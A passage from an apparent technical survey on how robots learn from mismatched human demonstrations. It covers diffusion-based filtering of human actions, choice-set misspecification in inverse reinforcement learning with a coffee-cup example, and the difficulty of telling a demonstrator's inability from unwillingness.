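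This raised the success rate of BeyondMimic, a strong tracking method, from 89.5 to 96.2 percent. Repairing the human recordings accounted for less than one point of the gain, so most of the remaining failures came from fitting the motion to the robot. When Yuan and colleagues deliberately corrupted the recordings, success fell to 62.5 percent, and the full repair brought it back to 94.3. The repair also raised success from 78 to 86 percent on motions that PhySINK had retargeted, so PhySINK's penalties had left some of them hard to execute. Repair may matter more with larger datasets. In one *OmniTrack* (2026) experiment, adding more raw retargeted motions made learning worse, while physically consistent ones allowed stable training. However, Yuan and colleagues compared repaired motions only with unrepaired ones, not with a filtered version of the same collection.

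Tracking success is also an incomplete test of a repair, because a repair can make the reference easier for the robot to follow by removing what was distinctive about the person's movement. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Level Motion Imitation for Humanoid Robots*, tried to prevent this in an earlier repair method. It alternates between training the robot to follow a reference and adjusting the reference toward what the robot did. Without another constraint, the reference could become a copy of the robot's failures, so a second term keeps the adjusted motion close to the original in a compressed description of its rhythm and size.

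Even a motion that stays close to the original may no longer serve its purpose. Suppose a person steps over a 40 cm barrier by lifting each foot to 45 cm, but the robot can lift its feet only to 38 cm. A repair that lowers the step by 7 cm would pass PHUMA's fidelity test, but the robot would kick the barrier. The recording contains the person's body but not the barrier, so the optimization would not account for it.

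### Learning from human actions through noise

*X-DIFFUSION* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) leaves human recordings unchanged but limits what a robot learns from each. It builds on diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise.

To train a diffusion policy, engineers take a demonstrated sequence of actions and add random noise to it in many small steps, until nothing of the original is visible. A neural network receives a noisy version, the step number and the robot's current situation, and learns to remove the noise. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, which determines the rough course of the movement in the first rounds and its details in the last.

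Noise also hides differences between bodies. After k steps, each number in the sequence is

√a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

where a falls from 1 toward 0 as k grows. Suppose a person's wrist angle differs from the robot's usual one by 1 unit. When a is 0.99, the difference is still about ten times the typical size of the noise. When a is 0.5 they are equal, and when a is 0.1 the difference is a third of the noise. A difference of only 0.1 units would already be no larger than the noise when a is 0.99. Small mismatches therefore vanish after a little noise and large ones only after a lot.

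The system first puts human and robot actions into the same form. Two cameras track the person's hand, and software converts the position of the thumb and index finger into a position, orientation and opening for a robot gripper. A classifier then looks at a noisy action sequence, the noise step and the current situation, and estimates the probability that the actions came from the robot. It trains on equal numbers of human and robot examples, so that it can't do well merely by guessing the more common source. For each human action sequence A,

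k* = the first step k at which the classifier's output for the noisy A is at least 0.5

From that step on, the human sequence can help train the policy:

loss = E_robot[ℓ] + E_human[ℓ if k ≥ k*, otherwise 0]

where ℓ is the error in removing the noise. Robot demonstrations count at every step.

In one of the tasks, the robot has to move a frying pan from a stove to a plate. Some people grasped the pan from above, which the robot can do, and others from the side, which it can't. Pace and colleagues found that a little noise was enough to stop the classifier from identifying top-down grasps as human, but side grasps needed much more. Suppose there are 100 noise steps, and k* is 15 for a top-down grasp and 70 for a side grasp. At step 80, both recordings train the policy, and both show the hand going to the pan and then to the plate. At step 40, only the top-down recording is used, so the policy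 learns to approach from above. At step 5, neither is used, and the policy learns the exact placement of the gripper from robot demonstrations alone.

The researchers tested this on a seven-joint Franka Panda arm. Besides moving the pan, the arm had to close a drawer, push a plate between a fork and a knife, hang a mug on a rack and stand a bottle upright. For each task they collected 5 robot demonstrations and 100 human ones, and gave each trained policy ten trials. X-Diffusion had the highest success rate on all five tasks. Methods that trained on all the human data without this restriction did little better than a policy trained on the robot demonstrations alone, and one did worse.

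Pace and colleagues report an average improvement of 16 percent but don't say whether they mean percentage points. If they do, the gain is eight more successes in 50 trials, which would be weak evidence by itself. The result is more convincing because the method led on every task.

The researchers also compared X-Diffusion with filtering, in which they replayed every human demonstration on the robot and discarded those that failed, about half. A policy trained on the remaining half did better than one trained on everything, and X-Diffusion did better still on every task. All of these policies had the same design, so this is the paper's cleanest comparison. X-Diffusion may have done better than filtering because it used the rough guidance in the discarded half, or because it ignored fine details in the half that passed, since nearly all the human demonstrations differed somewhat from the robot's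 movements. Applying X-Diffusion to only the demonstrations that passed would have distinguished between these explanations, but the researchers did not report that test.

### Looking human is not the same as being infeasible

Like the discriminators in adversarial imitation, X-Diffusion's classifier only compares how common something is in two sets of data. It doesn't test whether the robot can perform an action. With balanced training data, an ideal classifier outputs at least 0.5 when, in a given situation, the noisy action is at least as common in the robot's recordings as in the human ones. The classifier can therefore classify an action as human either because the robot can't perform it or because the five robot demonstrations happened not to include it.

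Suppose all five demonstrations show the robot arm approaching the pan from the left. The arm could copy a person who approaches from the right, but the classifier can easily recognize the movement as human, so the policy learns only its rough course. The same confusion between untried and impossible steps arises when a robot judges feasibility by its own experience. Here, that experience is five demonstrations. The opposite mistake can occur when a person holds a gripper-like pose but relies on the friction of soft fingertips, which the recorded poses do not show. Such an action could pass as a robot's at low noise and still fail with metal jaws.

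Pace and colleagues found that k* was lower for feasible human actions than for infeasible ones, so the classifier does detect feasibility to some extent. Its mistakes also do less harm than a filter's, because a misjudged recording still contributes at high noise. But the method could work poorly when a person uses a joystick to give the robot demonstrations. The classifier would then recognize a smooth human reach as human even if the arm could match it, and the robot would learn its fine movements from the more restricted joystick demonstrations.

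### Keeping only the correction or the intent

A system can also take the same limited information from every recording, rather than varying how much it takes from each. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for recovering from mistakes, such as a badly placed cube. People can stage and record such recoveries about ten times as fast as they can collect them by steering a robot. From each human recording, the system keeps only four numbers, which describe the timing and size of the correction still needed. It drops the direction, the contacts and the hand's exact path, and the robot learns those aspects of the movement from its own demonstrations.

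Each policy attempted each of four tasks 20 times, starting from a failed state. With 50 robot demonstrations of recovery and no human data, the robot recovered 52.5 percent of the time. Adding 300 full human recordings raised this to 71.2 percent, and using only the timing and size of the human corrections raised it further, to 85.0 percent. But with human recoveries and none of its own, the robot succeeded only 8.8 percent of the time, because it had hardly any examples of making corrections with its own gripper.

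*LUCID* (Gupta, Shi and Yuan, 2026) went further and used no robot demonstrations. One neural network, the intent model, learns from human video to predict how points on an object will move over the next second, along with a rough position and orientation for the palm, given the current camera view. The researchers trained it on 20,000 clips, mostly from YouTube, for each of three household tasks. During training, they heavily altered the pixels showing people so that the model would not depend on seeing a human hand.

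A separate policy controls the robot's joints. It learns entirely in simulation, by moving randomly generated objects along randomly generated paths. Its main reward is for keeping the object on its path. Following the palm earns only a supplementary reward, so the robot can deviate from the human hand position when its body requires it. Each type of robot needs its own control policy, but all types can use the same intent model.

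With a four-fingered robot hand, LUCID succeeded in 73 percent of 90 trials of stirring, wiping and putting objects in a bin. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues used a video generator to plan the whole task once at the start. The same control policy succeeded 28 percent of the time when given that plan. The difference mostly shows the value of looking again after something goes wrong, such as a missed grasp. It doesn't show whether separating intent from movement works better than imitating the human movement, because both systems separated them.

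A test with two robot bodies addresses that question more directly. The researchers trained intent models on about an hour of smartphone video for each of two further tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place and threading a cable through fixtures. Using the same intent models, the robot hand and a two-jawed gripper each succeeded in 19 of 30 trials. The gripper did better with the cable, which the hand had trouble pinching. A filter based on similarity to the demonstrator's body would not have predicted this, since the people in the videos had hands.

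### What each treatment loses

Filtering removes whole activities as well as individual movements. PHUMA's filter removes clips of people sitting on chairs, because the simulation has no chair and the robot would fall. The robot's body may be able to sit, but a robot trained on the remaining clips gets no examples of people sitting down.

Repair keeps the activity but can change the part of the motion that mattered, as with the step over the barrier. Automatic measures are more likely to miss this loss than the loss from filtering, because the repaired clip still counts toward the dataset's size and the robot tracks it well. Someone would have to check whether the robot still achieves what the person achieved, which requires a record of the objects involved.

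Using only part of the human motion reduces both problems but discards detail that a particular robot could have used. Gupta and colleagues note that LUCID does not pass on finger positions or fine contacts with the object. This matters little for a two-jawed gripper, but a robot with a humanlike hand has to learn in simulation how to hold a spoon, even though thousands of the clips show it.

LUCID also keeps more of the demonstrator's behavior than the word "intent" suggests. Its model predicts where a person would move the object over the next second, so its predictions include the person's pace and route. If people in the videos carry a heavy pot slowly, or set it down halfway to change their grip, the predicted path will include the slow carry and the stop. A robot arm will reproduce these even if it is strong enough not to need them, because the model hasn't learned why people move the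 pot that way.

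## Inferring goals from what the demonstrator could have done

To find out why people carry a heavy pot slowly, a robot would have to consider how else they could have carried it. If they could easily have gone faster, they probably wanted to go slowly, but if the pot was too heavy to carry any faster, their pace is weak evidence of what they wanted.

Everyday choices also have to be judged against the options available. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives the example of someone who leaves an ice cream shop with chocolate. If the shop had ten flavors, this person probably likes chocolate a lot. If it had two, they may only have preferred it to the other one. *Choice Context Matters* (Misbach, 2026) describes research in which people largely ignored how many options someone had when judging that person's preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning usually has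 a related flaw, because it assumes that the demonstrator could have shown anything the robot can do.

### A model of choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations and many other kinds of human feedback as choices from a set of options, the choice set C. They assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they tend to choose options with a high reward but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is

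P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, including c itself. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 4 and one option's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, they are e², or about 7.4, times as likely to choose the better one. Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that a person's choices come within some margin of the best possible reward on average, and are otherwise as random as possible.

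The robot starts with a prior probability P(r) for each reward function it considers. After seeing the choice, it updates these with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) × P(r)

The options the person passed over affect the result through the sum in the first formula. If a reward function gives one of them a very high reward, the person's actual choice is less likely under that function, so the robot lowers the function's probability.

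For some kinds of feedback, the choice set is obvious. When someone picks the better of two trajectories, the set contains those two. When someone switches a robot off, the set contains switching it off and letting it continue. For a demonstration, the set contains every trajectory the person could have shown, and nobody lists these. Jeon and colleagues warn that relying on such an implicit set is risky, because the robot may assume the wrong set and then infer a worse reward.

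### Three quarters of a cup

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm is so hard to control that the person spills most of the coffee even on their best attempt. The robot has to work out whether the person tilted the cup on purpose.

A small calculation shows how much the inferred goal depends on the choice set. Suppose β is 4 and the person, who can spill only 75 or 100 percent of the coffee, spills 75 percent. The robot initially considers two goals equally likely. The reward is minus the fraction spilled if the person wants the cup upright, and plus the fraction spilled if the person wants to pour the coffee out.

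If the robot assumes that the person could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, the probability of their showing 75 is

```
wants it upright:  e^−3 / (e^0 + e^−1 + e^−2 + e^−3 + e^−4) = 0.032
wants it poured:   e^3  / (e^0 + e^1  + e^2  + e^3  + e^4)  = 0.234
```

The probability that the person wants the cup upright is then 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.234), or 12 percent. With the true choice set, the sums contain only the terms for 75 and 100 percent. The two likelihoods become 0.73 and 0.27, so the robot reaches the right conclusion. If the robot assumes the person had no other option, both likelihoods are 1 and it learns nothing.

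| Amounts the robot thinks the person could spill | Probability of "upright" after one demonstration | After three identical demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 12% | 0.25% |
| 75 or 100% (true) | 73% | 95% |
| 75% only | 50% | 50% |

More data makes the error worse, because the robot becomes nearly certain of the wrong goal. Changing the rationality parameter β does not fix the error either. With all five options, the odds in favor of "upright" are e^(−β/2) to 1, which is less than even for any β above zero. Assuming the person is less rational only moves the estimate back toward 50 percent.

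### Ways to get the choice set wrong

People can also lack an option because they did not notice it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without seeing the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

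Freedman and colleagues classify errors in the robot's assumed set of options by how that set relates to the person's true set, and by whether the best option across both sets was available to the person. They leave out cases in which the person does something outside the assumed set, because that would show that the set was wrong.

They tested each class in four simulated worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid. The simulated person had to travel from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. Crossing lava and taking steps both reduced the reward, but the robot was not told by how much. For each class, the researchers generated 24 pairs of true and assumed choice sets. The person always chose the best path in the true set, and the robot inferred the reward twice, once using each set. The table shows the average regret, the true reward lost by using the wrong set. A negative number means the error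 happened to help.

| Class | Robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the true set | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | The true set and more | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Partly overlaps the true set | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | The true set and more | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Partly overlaps the true set | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

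The median regret was zero in every class, so assuming the wrong set of options often made no difference to what the robot did. The largest regrets came in class B3, where the robot assumed the person had some options they lacked and left out some they had. One of these errors produced a regret of 24.7.

In the coffee example, a robot makes this kind of error if it assumes that the person could have spilled 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent, but not 100. The person then seems to have chosen the worst available option for keeping the cup upright, and the probability of "upright" falls to 5 percent. A similar error occurred in one of the grids, where the person had only two poor paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared this path with others that were all shorter and had less lava, and inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

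Freedman and colleagues show that if the person had at least two options, their choice can be the worst in the robot's set only in class B3. But the robot can favor the wrong reward even when the choice isn't the worst in its set, as in the coffee example with all five amounts, which belongs to class B2.

The researchers also tested a more realistic error in a fifth grid. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The person had to cross some lava to reach the goal, so the robot misjudged what the person wanted, with a regret of 0.67.

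Some errors cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if any pair of true and assumed sets is as likely as the same pair reversed, and the person makes the same choice from either set. Suppose the robot loses 3 points by assuming set X when the true set is Y. If the sets are swapped, the person still makes the same choice, so each set leads the robot to the same inference as before. The robot now gains 3 points by mistakenly assuming Y. This symmetry explains why the results for A1 and A2 are exact opposites. An error can help because even a correct inference from one demonstration is only a best guess, and a mistake sometimes moves it closer to the truth.

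### Comparing a demonstration with simpler ones

Jonnavittula and Losey argue that robots will always be somewhat wrong about what a person can do, so they should err on the side of underestimating it. Their supporting proofs assume that the person always chooses the best available option (an infinite β), that the robot's set includes the demonstration, and that no two trajectories have the same reward. The demonstration then has a likelihood of 1 under any reward function that makes it the best option in the robot's set, and 0 under any other.

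Adding options to the set that a robot assumes the person could choose from can only rule out more reward functions. A robot that overestimates the person's abilities is therefore at least as certain as one that knows the true set. At worst, it becomes sure of the wrong reward, because it rules out the true one for favoring something the person could not do. A robot that underestimates the person is at most as certain as one that knows the true set, and at worst it learns nothing, as when its set contains only the demonstration.

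The assumption that the demonstrator chooses perfectly is strong. In the coffee example with all five amounts, it would rule out both rewards, because a perfect demonstrator would have spilled either nothing or everything.

Waiting for a person to show everything they can do is an unreliable way for a robot to avoid guessing, because people who are trying to teach usually show their best attempts. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user who can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely. With a β of 5 and rewards scaled from 0 to 1, they calculate that the chance of seeing even one overturned cup in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent.

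Their method therefore constructs alternatives from each demonstration, on the theory that the person could also have done something similar or simpler. It does this in three ways:

- Noisy deformations change the path slightly at random, as if the person had made small slips with the joystick.
- Sparse inputs follow a similar path using fewer commands.
- Consistent inputs follow a similar path while changing the commands as little as possible.

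To find the last two, the robot searches for a sequence of commands U that minimizes

```
sparse:       ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ × (total size of the commands)²
consistent:   ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ × Σ (change from one command to the next)²
```

where ξ is the demonstrated path and g(U) is the path that the commands would produce. A larger λ gives simpler commands but a less similar path. The robot adds the resulting paths to the demonstrations and uses them all as the choice set.

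For example, suppose the cup tilts whenever the arm moves across the table, and the person keeps correcting it. If the person had corrected it less, more coffee would have spilled. Compared with these alternatives, the demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright.

Jonnavittula and Losey simulated four kinds of limited user. The first steered a point around lava but could see only a short distance. The second balanced a pole on a cart and the third landed a spacecraft, and both were limited in how often they could change their commands. The fourth drove three race cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. A robot that used all three kinds of alternative inferred the users' goals from their imperfect demonstrations. A robot that assumed the users could do anything became overconfident. A third robot, which used only noisy deformations and was based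 on a method for ranking demonstrations, was overly cautious.

### A study with ten users

The researchers then asked ten students to control a seven-joint Franka arm with a two-axis joystick. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks:

- putting trash in a bin behind an obstacle, which required rotating the gripper when the student could only change its position
- stacking a marker carefully while the researchers added random noise to the arm's motion
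- carrying coffee upright when moving the arm also tilted the cup

The robot using the full method inferred the intended reward more accurately than the other two robots, and its behavior came closer to what the students wanted. The students also rated it higher in a survey (p < 0.01). Noisy deformations alone were not enough, perhaps because the alternatives they add can cancel each other out. In the coffee example, if noise adds one alternative that spills 50 percent and another that spills 100, the probability of "upright" stays at 50 percent. Simpler alternatives are more useful because they tend to be worse than the demonstration.

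However, all three tasks prevented people from showing what they wanted. A robot that always assumes people meant to do better should perform well under these conditions, so the study can't show how often such a robot would misread someone who did exactly what they intended. The students' limits were also artificial and may differ from those of the disabled users for whom Jonnavittula and Losey designed the method.

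### Whether to assume too much or too little

Freedman and colleagues instead suggest that a robot should assume a large choice set, since this makes the mildly helpful class A2 more likely and the harmful class B3 less likely.

The symmetry theorem requires the person to make the same choice from either set of options. Someone who wants the coffee upright would spill none if they could spill as little as they liked, but they spill 75 percent when they have only the true options. The theorem therefore does not apply to the coffee example, or to any constrained demonstrator who would have done something better with the learner's abilities.

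The experiments are more relevant, and for a constrained demonstrator they support Jonnavittula and Losey. The benefit of a large set in class A2 was only 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero given how much the 24 results varied. It also arose only when the person could choose the best option. When they could not, a large set had an average regret of 0.23. If the robot instead considers only what the person can do, the unavailable best option is excluded and the error falls in class A1, where the average regret was 0.04. These averages come from randomly generated sets in small grids, so they show at most the direction of the effect.

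The two papers' results on confidence also differ. In Freedman and colleagues' tests, robots with too small a set were usually overconfident and those with too large a set were usually underconfident, the reverse of what Jonnavittula and Losey proved. The likely reason is that the robots in the grids allowed for imperfect choices. Suppose someone can spill 0, 10, 20 or 100 percent of the coffee and spills none. With a β of 4, the probability of "upright" is 96.5 percent. If the robot leaves out the 10 and 20 percent options, the probability rises to 98.2 percent. Those options were nearly as good as spilling none, and someone who sometimes chooses imperfectly might well have picked them, so leaving them out makes the choice look more decisive than it was. With perfect choices this effect disappears, and a smaller set can only reduce confidence.

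Allowing for imperfect choices also weakens the guarantee that a robot will at worst learn nothing if it underestimates what the person can do. Someone who wants to pour out the coffee and can spill any of the five amounts will spill only 75 percent about 23 percent of the time. If the robot assumes that 75 and 100 percent were the only options, it will infer that the person probably wanted the cup upright.

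What the set contains therefore matters more than its size. The robot can infer the person's goal more easily if the set includes worse options that were available to the person, but better options that weren't available mislead it. The robot can't tell which options are better until it knows the reward, so Jonnavittula and Losey assume that simpler behavior is usually both possible for the person and worse.

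### Simplicity as a guess about ability

That assumption is a guess about what the person can do. The method treats steady commands as easier than changing ones, but a user with a hand tremor may find it harder to hold a joystick still than to move it, and the steady alternative would then be something they could not have done. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that an engineer has to tune the settings for generating alternatives, such as λ and the amount of noise, and that the right values may depend on the environment. These settings determine how capable the robot assumes the person is.

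Building the alternatives from the demonstration creates another problem. Suppose a crude rule always adds an alternative in which another 25 percent of the coffee spills. Whether the person spilled 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent, the robot would compare this with something worse and put the probability of "upright" at 73 percent. If the person spilled everything, there would be no worse alternative and the probability would stay at 50 percent, so no single demonstration could convince the robot that someone wanted to empty the cup.

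Jonnavittula and Losey's rule is less crude because it simplifies the joystick commands rather than the outcome. Someone who tips the cup on purpose usually has to command the tilt, and fewer commands would have spilled less coffee, so the robot could recognize that they meant to pour. But if the cup tilts whenever the arm moves, someone who wants it empty can let it tilt, and the robot has little evidence of their intention.

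Economists face the same problem when they estimate what shoppers want without knowing which products those shoppers considered. *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2021) covers the two most popular remedies. One averages over the choice sets the shopper might have had. The other, called differencing out, uses the shopper's own choices to build a smaller set within the true one.

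The second remedy resembles Jonnavittula and Losey's approach, but it depends on a condition that the economists first missed. They explain in the following year's *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* that the usual formula is valid only if every option in the smaller set would have led to that same set. In the coffee example, a robot that sees 75 percent might build the set of 75 and 100. If it would have built a different set after seeing 100, the formula needs an extra term. The economists' simulations showed no clear harm from breaking this condition, so the error may often be small in practice. But a robot that only ever adds worse alternatives breaks the condition more systematically.

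Averaging over possible choice sets is safer in the coffee example. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the full set of five amounts and the true set of two. The probability of "upright" is then 60 percent after one demonstration and 92 percent after three. After three, the robot also assigns a 97 percent probability to the person having only two options, because someone with all five would be unlikely to spill exactly 75 percent three times in a row, whatever they wanted. This works only if the sets the robot includes contain the true one or something close to it.

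### Later attempts to infer what people meant

A later method from the same laboratory, *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025), learns a policy without inferring a reward. It treats every action near the recorded one as something the person might have meant, and trains the robot to choose confidently among these actions and behave consistently in similar situations. If a person teaching air hockey usually hits the puck but sometimes misses, the robot can learn to hit it every time. In tests that included data from 20 people, the method generally learned better than others that used only the demonstrations.

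The engineer still has to guess how skilled the person is to decide how far from the recorded actions to search. Sagheb and Losey recommend a radius of about 0.2 for experts and up to 0.5 for novices, after scaling the actions to a standard range. The method also handles mistakes that vary between demonstrations better than it handles fixed limits. If the joystick tilts the cup the same way in every demonstration, the robot is likely to learn the tilt as part of the consistent pattern.

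The system in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) looks for a short program that describes what the demonstrator was trying to do. To save computation, it only checks whether a demonstration satisfies the program, instead of comparing alternatives in detail. It therefore can't infer a task that none of the demonstrations achieved, such as keeping coffee upright when the demonstrator always spilled it.

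*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns to infer rewards from examples of behavior labeled with the rewards behind them, instead of relying on a hand-chosen model of human behavior. It uses labels because behavior alone is generally not enough to determine both a person's reward and how they choose. The method avoids guessing the demonstrator's abilities, but it needs labeled data, which would have to include people with limits similar to the demonstrator's.

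Limits on attention can be just as misleading as limits on control. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver whose attention was biased toward some kinds of objects on the road, then looked for the reward that best explained them, assuming that the driver noticed everything. The search could also adjust the driver's rationality, rate of random actions and concern for the future, but in this scenario even the best fit could not properly capture the driver's behavior. A robot that is wrong about what someone noticed may therefore find no reward that explains what they did.

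### Asking the person

A robot can also ask people what they meant. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who keeps a coffee cup upright but carries it past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Their robot measures how much each feature, such as the distance to the laptop, varies between demonstrations. If a relevant feature varies a lot, the robot says it is uncertain about that feature and asks for more demonstrations.

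Twelve people tried this with a Franka arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved its score by an average of 0.021, about 2 percent of the range between the worst and best trajectories. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behavior. The effect was consistent but small. The researchers had also told everyone which features mattered and made sure the robot always named the right one.

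This approach works better when people forgot about part of the task than when they can't do it. If the joystick always tilts the cup by about the same amount, the tilt will vary little between demonstrations, and the robot may conclude that the person controlled the tilt carefully. Even if the robot asked about the tilt, the person could only show it another tilted cup.

Comparisons avoid this problem because the robot produces both options. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers have the robot show two trajectories and ask which is better. The choice set contains exactly those two, so what the person can do with a joystick no longer matters. In the coffee example, suppose the robot shows one trajectory that spills nothing and one that spills 75 percent, and the person picks the first. With a β of 4, the probability of "upright" rises from 50 to 95 percent, the same increase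 as from three demonstrations with the true choice set.

The robot starts from what it learned in the demonstrations about features the person handled consistently, but discards its estimates for features the person seemed to neglect. It then asks the person to compare two trajectories, chosen so that the answer should be as informative as possible. In simulation, after five questions, this led to a reward 13 percent higher on average than the standard way of choosing questions, and up to 31 percent higher in one case. In a study with 12 people, both this starting point and an explanation of what to look for significantly improved the result.

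Answering questions also takes less physical effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who answered questions rated the physical demand at 3.8, while a separate group who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study rated it at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

However, telling people what to look for has a drawback. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the feature the robot named compared with the others. In the simulations, people who received an explanation considered only that feature, so the robot could not learn from their answers how to weigh it against the rest. When the demonstrations had neglected just one feature, the explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the robot's performance declined.

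The robot must also generate a good trajectory before anyone can choose it, and people must be able to tell that it is better. Merker and colleagues showed the trajectories in simulation because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would have been unsafe. Jeon and colleagues found in their tests that demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and that comparisons became more useful later. A person who can show only a tilted cup can therefore still give the robot a rough idea of the task, then use comparisons to correct the tilt caused by the joystick.

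## Telling inability from unwillingness

To compare a demonstration with its alternatives, a robot has to know which alternatives the demonstrator had. Ideally it would learn this from behavior, along with the goal. But a demonstrator who never does something may be unable or unwilling to do it, and the behavior can be identical in both cases.

### The ramp and the stairs

Suppose a robot watches a person enter the same building every day. The ramp takes 30 steps and the stairs take 10, but the person always uses the ramp. They would do this whether they were unable to climb stairs or disliked stairs enough to walk 20 extra steps to avoid them.

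The difference between inability and unwillingness matters if the robot can climb stairs and has to carry the person's shopping inside. If the person cannot climb the stairs, the robot should take them because they are quicker. If the person avoids the stairs because a baby sleeps nearby, the robot should avoid them too.

Watching the person make more trips in the same building hardly helps. If the person always chooses the best option, both explanations predict every further trip with certainty, so more trips don't change their relative odds. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, repetition rules out only mild dislikes. With a β of 1 per step, someone whose dislike of stairs is equivalent to 25 steps of walking takes the ramp 99.3 percent of the time, and has a 51 percent chance of taking it 100 times in a row. If the dislike is equivalent to 40 steps, 100 ramp trips in a row are almost certain.

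Different scenes are more informative. The table shows what three people would do if they always chose the best option they had.

| Scene | Cannot climb | Dislikes stairs by 25 steps | Dislikes stairs by 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-step ramp or 10-step stairs | Ramp | Ramp | Ramp |
| 60-step ramp or 10-step stairs | Ramp | Stairs | Ramp |
| Stairs only, goal worth 100 steps | Stays below | Climbs | Stays below |
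| Stairs only, goal worth 500 steps | Stays below | Climbs | Climbs |

A robot that sees a person climb stairs once knows that they can. A person who stays below may be unable to climb, may dislike stairs, or may not want what is upstairs, so the robot also has to know what the goal is worth to them. If they give up a goal worth 500 steps to them, they either cannot climb or dislike stairs by the equivalent of more than 490 steps.

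Even when a robot has learned that a person can climb stairs, it needs more information to decide whether to take the stairs itself. A person with a painful knee, for example, can climb the stairs but prefers the ramp. The robot has no knee pain, so it has to determine whether the person's reason for avoiding the stairs also applies to a robot.

### Any reward can fit any behavior

The scenes in the table are informative only if the person acts sensibly on what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can learn without that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior. The observer sees the resulting policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

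Every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because some planner ignores the reward and produces π. The person at the ramp might love stairs but have a planner that never picks them. The planner can include biases, bad habits and unrecorded inabilities. Without further assumptions, an observer who tries to serve the person's goals cannot rule out an outcome at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

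The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find three useless pairs that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that always produces the observed behavior
- a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does in each state, with a planner that maximizes the immediate reward
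- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimizes it

A few extra lines of code turn a description of the policy into any of these pairs of goal and planning method. The correct pair must also contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the others. Simplicity also fails to distinguish the correct pair from one in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible.

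Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove that the explanation people would find sensible must be more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. For example, it has to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and how much less it changes what they will pay for wine. The result also depends on the programming language. A contrived language could express the sensible explanation very briefly, but choosing such a language would require already knowing that explanation.

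Watching the person in more scenes does not remove the difficulty, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person does in every state. Someone who finally climbs the stairs to a goal they seem to value could in theory hate the goal and plan terribly. Nobody would believe this, but Armstrong and Mindermann attribute that disbelief to "normative assumptions" that people share about one another, which an observer cannot get from observation alone.

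Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help distinguish inability from unwillingness. In one example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game. She may want to win Bob's money and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might tell them apart, if it was clear what each part of the reasoning referred to.

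Physical limits are easier to check than motives. A doctor can find out whether someone is able to climb stairs without assuming anything about what they want. The theorem is therefore less of a problem for physical limits, if someone measures them, than for limits on attention, knowledge or planning.

Otherwise, a method has to assume part of the answer, usually that people are Boltzmann-rational and that the observer knows the dynamics they face. If both assumptions hold and the observer knows the whole policy, inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Together, these assumptions are very strong for a mismatched demonstrator, because knowing the dynamics includes knowing what the person could do.

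### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

People may also fail to get what they want because they are wrong about the effects of their actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) tries to infer these false beliefs by assuming that people act nearly optimally given the dynamics they believe in. If someone always brakes too late, the method searches for false dynamics under which braking at that moment would have been right.

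The method treats people as Boltzmann-rational and gives action *a* in state *s* the value

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

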